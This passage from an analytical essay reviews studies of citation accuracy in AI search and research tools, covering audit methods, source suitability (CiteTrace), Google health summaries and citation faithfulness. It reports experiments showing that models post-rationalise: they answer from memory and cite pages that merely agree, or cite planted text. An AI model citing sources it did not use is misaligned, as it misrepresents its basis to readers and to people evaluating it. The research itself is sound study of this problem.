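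Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a citation accuracy of 93.7% on DeepResearch Bench in 2025, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.8% in *Cited but Not Verified*. This gap doesn't show that models have become worse, because the studies used different methods. Both judge each citation alone, so claims that need several sources together can't explain the gap by themselves. But *Cited but Not Verified* tests whole sentences, which fail if the source lacks a single detail, and it applies citations to earlier sentences too. Its agents were also told to do at least a set amount of searching. All of these would tend to lower the score, and the two judges may also differ in strictness. No one has measured how much each factor contributes.

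The gap between Google's short summaries (89%) and the long reports in *Cited but Not Verified* (55% on average) does not measure the effect of length either, because the two audits also differ in almost every other row of the table. Testing that effect would require short and long texts from the same system, scored in the same way.

DRACO's citation scores don't belong in any of these comparisons, even when the numbers are close, because they measure whether a model cites the expected documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.2% for citation quality on DRACO and 54.2% on the factual test in *Cited but Not Verified*, which measures whether pages support the sentences that cite them. The Smolagents agent that scored 4.78 on DREAM also runs on Opus 4.6, but that score has very little to do with the other two.

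Comparisons within one audit are safer, because every system answers the same questions and is scored by the same judge. In 2023, for example, Perplexity.ai cited more of its statements correctly than YouChat. The scoring method can still favour one style of writing. Separate scoring, for instance, favours models that cite one source per sentence. The headline figure can also change with the choice of denominator. In the 50-question test of AI-Q described earlier, the original system's citation recall was 23 points lower than its precision, for the same reports and the same judge.

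Applying several audits' methods to the same set of reports would be the best way to learn how much of the gap between 55% and 80% or 90% comes from the systems and how much from the scoring. The reports that Du and colleagues published from their benchmark could be used for this, and Rao and colleagues have already reused them to test links.

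## What a supported claim can still get wrong

A report can mislead its readers even if every claim in it passes the strictest support test. Its sources may be false, out of date or unsuitable for the question. It may leave out facts that would change a reader's conclusion. The model may also have answered from memory and cited a page that happened to agree.

### False and outdated sources

A support test passes a claim that repeats an error in its source, as with Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking. Language models often repeat such errors. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had six small open models answer questions from retrieved passages. They then replaced a number in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked again. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a clear result in 420 cases. It repeated the false number without comment in 224, repeated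 it with a warning that the source seemed wrong in 140, and kept the original number in 56. The other models almost never gave such a warning.

A judge who compares these answers with the altered passages should accept the 224 false ones and reject the 56 that kept the original number. When the sources are wrong, a higher support score can therefore mean more false answers. The 140 answers that gave the source's number but expressed doubt about it are probably the most useful to a reader.

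A source can also be right when it appears and wrong later. Suppose a 1965 guidebook calls the Halden bridge the most important crossing in the region, but a motorway bridge has since taken most of the traffic. A strict judge should reject the guidebook as support for "It remains the most important crossing", because "remains" refers to when the claim was written. But the judge may well accept the guidebook's text if it is on an undated web page.

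### The wrong kind of source

When someone asked why they should avoid exercise after donating blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog for the risks of dizziness and bruising. The blog supports the claim almost word for word. But most people would want medical advice to come from a blood service or a health agency, even if the blog is right.

This example comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that *Verified Misguidance* introduced in May 2026. The researchers asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to bicycles. GPT-4o mini then judged 761,495 pairs of citations and sources on three scales from 1 to 5, where a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

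| Scale | What it rates | Example of a failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer–source fidelity | Whether the page backs the sentence that cites it | The claim isn't on the page | 30.6% |
| Source suitability | Whether this type of publisher is credible on the page's subject | A personal blog about medicine | 27.1% |
| Intent–purpose alignment | Whether the page's purpose fits the question | A sales page cited for a simple fact | 5.1% |

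The suitability score comes from a fixed grid of ten subjects and six types of publisher. A forum post scores 5 for programming, where sites like Stack Overflow are often the best authority, but 1 for medicine. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% for other subjects.

The grid makes it possible to score hundreds of thousands of citations, but it is crude. For example, a careful doctor's blog fails while an outdated government page passes. The grid also uses the subject of the page, not the question, so it doesn't quite measure whether a source suits the question. Only the alignment scale takes the question into account.

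The researchers describe a trade-off in which models that represent their sources faithfully tend to choose unsuitable ones. The table shows failure rates by company.

| Company | Fidelity failures | Unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

The pattern depends heavily on OpenAI. Anthropic, Perplexity and Google have nearly the same rate of unsuitable sources, although Google's rate of fidelity failures is about two and a half times Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 12.8% and 31.8% respectively. These figures are no evidence that a company must accept worse support to get better sources.

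The fidelity figures may not be fully comparable either. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a sentence that the citation doesn't cover. For Anthropic, they used the "cited_text" field from the company's search tool. In the blood donation example, this text is nearly identical to the page. If the field contains an extract from the page rather than Claude's own sentence, the judge was comparing pages with themselves, and Anthropic's low failure rate is much weaker evidence of fidelity.

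Whether a citation supports its claim has little to do with whether it is suitable. The published shares imply that about 6.6% of citations failed both tests, compared with the 8.3% expected if the failures were unrelated. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery likewise found that source credibility and claim support were largely independent in Google's AI Overviews.

### Are CiteTrace's rates lower bounds?

The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 web addresses the models cited. They call their failure rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because the hardest pages to retrieve were forums and blogs, which are often rated unsuitable under the grid. Software failed to open 68% of forum addresses and 55% of social media and blog addresses.

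But their software also couldn't read PDFs and Office files, which made up about a quarter of the failed addresses. The paper notes that the missing PDFs tend to be research papers and official documents, and that leaving them out inflates the rate of unsuitable sources. Yet it lists them as a reason to think the rates are too low.

The unread PDFs and Office files account for about 120,000 citations, and pages that blocked the software or didn't display properly account for about 248,000. By a rough calculation, if all the PDFs and Office files were suitable, about 40% of the pages in the second group would have to be unsuitable for the combined rate to reach 27.1%. That is possible but not certain, because forum posts are unsuitable under the grid only in medicine, law and finance.

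The argument is weaker still for fidelity, because a page that blocks software may support its claim as well as any other page. The judge also seems to have rejected some good citations. In one of the paper's examples of a fabricated claim, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers searched the page for "99.4%" and didn't find it. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a death rate of about 0.6%. The 99.4% figure follows from these estimates by simple arithmetic, which AIS allows.

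Other choices make the fidelity failure rate too low. A claim that exaggerates its source scores 4, and a claim that contradicts its source scores 3, so neither counts as a failure. Counting these citations, which make up 8.2% of the total, would raise the failure rate to 38.8%. There seems to be little reason to pass a citation whose source contradicts the claim. The reported rates are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

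### When the selection misleads

Suppose a third source on the Halden bridge reports that most of the £80,000 paid for widening it. Sources 1 and 2 would still support the claim that the repairs cost twice as much as the bridge, but a reader who didn't know about the widening might conclude that the original builders did a poor job.

Checking claims one at a time can't reveal this problem, because the missing fact is neither among the claims nor in the cited sources. A checker has to look beyond both and determine whether the missing fact would change what a reader concludes. Many omissions are harmless. For example, the passage doesn't name the bridge's architect, but this doesn't mislead the reader.

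The October 2026 study of Google's medical summaries, *Does the Citation Matter?*, offers some indirect evidence of how much answers leave out. The researchers asked Google 3,611 health questions and got a summary for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 then graded the summaries against criteria that doctors had already written for each question, such as explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

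The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points came from missing content and only 11% from errors. But the errors could be serious. For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these summaries included at least one.

A missing point doesn't always mislead, and the doctors wrote their criteria for somewhat longer answers than Google gives. But some omissions clearly can mislead. For example, a summary could describe a drug's benefits accurately, with a good citation for each, but leave out the symptom that means a patient should stop taking it.

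### Did better support go with better answers?

In the same study, the researchers also scored web pages on six signs of credibility, such as whether the page had an identifiable, qualified author. Pages that Google's summaries cited scored slightly lower on four of the six than the top five ordinary search results for the same question. After correcting for the errors of the model that judged support, the researchers estimate that the cited sources supported 56.7% of statements with citations, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

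There was almost no correlation (0.01) between a summary's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. The credibility of the sources was also only weakly correlated with the score, at 0.10 for one set of measures and −0.05 for the other.

This doesn't show that support is worthless. The model that judged support agreed with people on only 81 of 100 statements, and errors like these can hide a real relationship. The grading also rewards content that citations can't add, so a two-sentence answer with perfect citations would earn few points if the doctors expected ten pieces of advice. The correlation was slightly higher for short questions, at 0.06. Still, a patient can't use the share of supported statements to tell whether one of these summaries is good medical advice.

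The researchers suggest that the sources may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Google's model may also rely mainly on what it learned in training, or the system may write an answer first and then look for pages that support it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. To test the last two, researchers need to find out whether a model used the pages it cites.

### Citation faithfulness

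A citation is faithful if the source supports the statement and also influenced the model in writing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The text and the citation are the same in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

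To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The document gave no facts about the phrase, so a model that cited its real source should have had no reason to cite that document.

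When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, Command R+ cited that document 12% of the time. When they added it to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, the model cited the passage 57% of the time. The figure was 55% for passages the model had already cited for something else.

The abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The figure applies to one condition, after the researchers had planted text, and apparently only to the cases where the model repeated the original phrase, so it isn't the rate of unfaithful citations in the model's ordinary output. The test also shows only that citations can follow matching words, so the model may have taken its answer from the right passage and then attached the wrong citation.

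Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted a citation only if it was attached to the same claim as before. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

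This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one did slightly worse. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

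The experiment with false numbers is a more direct test of what a model used. If a model still gives the original number after the researchers have removed it from every passage, the number must have come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that this happened in 1.2% of clear cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of these claims.

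The rate also depends on how far the new number is from the original. Qwen2.5-14B kept the original year in 8.5% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Some of the resistance may therefore be due to the false date being implausible. In ordinary use, a model's memory and its sources usually agree, and when they do, the test can't show which of them produced the answer.

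Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model was no better than chance at telling remembered claims from those based on the passages. They attribute this to the nature of support tests, but their experiment doesn't quite show it, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered numbers, which a good entailment model should have detected. Their conclusion does hold for ordinary citations, because a claim that its source supports will pass a support test wherever the language model got it.

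### Who needs to know what the model used?

A reader checking a claim needs only a source that supports it. Source 1 is equally good evidence that the Halden bridge opened in 1931 whether the model read it before writing or found it afterwards. People also look up references for things they already know, and those references are still useful.

Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model didn't draw from it. This seems too strong, because the passage contains the same evidence either way. Their argument is stronger against a system that looks only for pages that agree with its answer, because agreement is then weaker evidence. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be so complex that readers have trouble judging support, which gives those readers more reason to care how the model reached its answer.

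To predict how a system will behave, we need to know what it relies on. Suppose a hospital tests a system on its current guidelines and finds that every citation supports its claim. If the model answered from memory rather than from the guidelines, the test doesn't reliably predict what will happen when the hospital changes a recommended dose. The model may keep giving the old dose while citing the new guideline.

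The trials with small changes to a year are most similar to this situation. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old number in 4.6% of them and Qwen2.5-14B in 8.5%. Newer and larger models may behave differently, but the hospital could run the same test by changing a few doses in a copy of its guidelines and checking whether the answers change. A support check would also catch the old doses, but only once the system had started giving them.

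### Why keep support separate?

Rashkin and colleagues kept truth and source quality out of AIS verdicts. Separate verdicts make the judge's task easier and show the writer what to fix. The writer can change an unsupported claim or its citation, but needs to look for a better source when the one supporting a medical claim is a blog.

A combined score would hide this difference. The two main failure rates in CiteTrace average 22% for Anthropic and 28% for OpenAI, which are fairly similar, even though CiteTrace's evidence suggests that Anthropic mainly needs better sources and OpenAI needs better support for its claims.

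Readers may not distinguish between a claim that its source supports and a claim that is true. *Verified Misguidance* and *Does the Citation Matter?* both cite research in which people trusted answers more when the answers had citations. A support score may add to that trust, even when the sources are wrong.

This objection is a convincing argument against publishing a support score alone, but not against measuring support separately. If a medical product displays "98% supported" beside its advice, it should also show who published the sources and when. Otherwise many patients will probably read the number as the chance that the advice is right.
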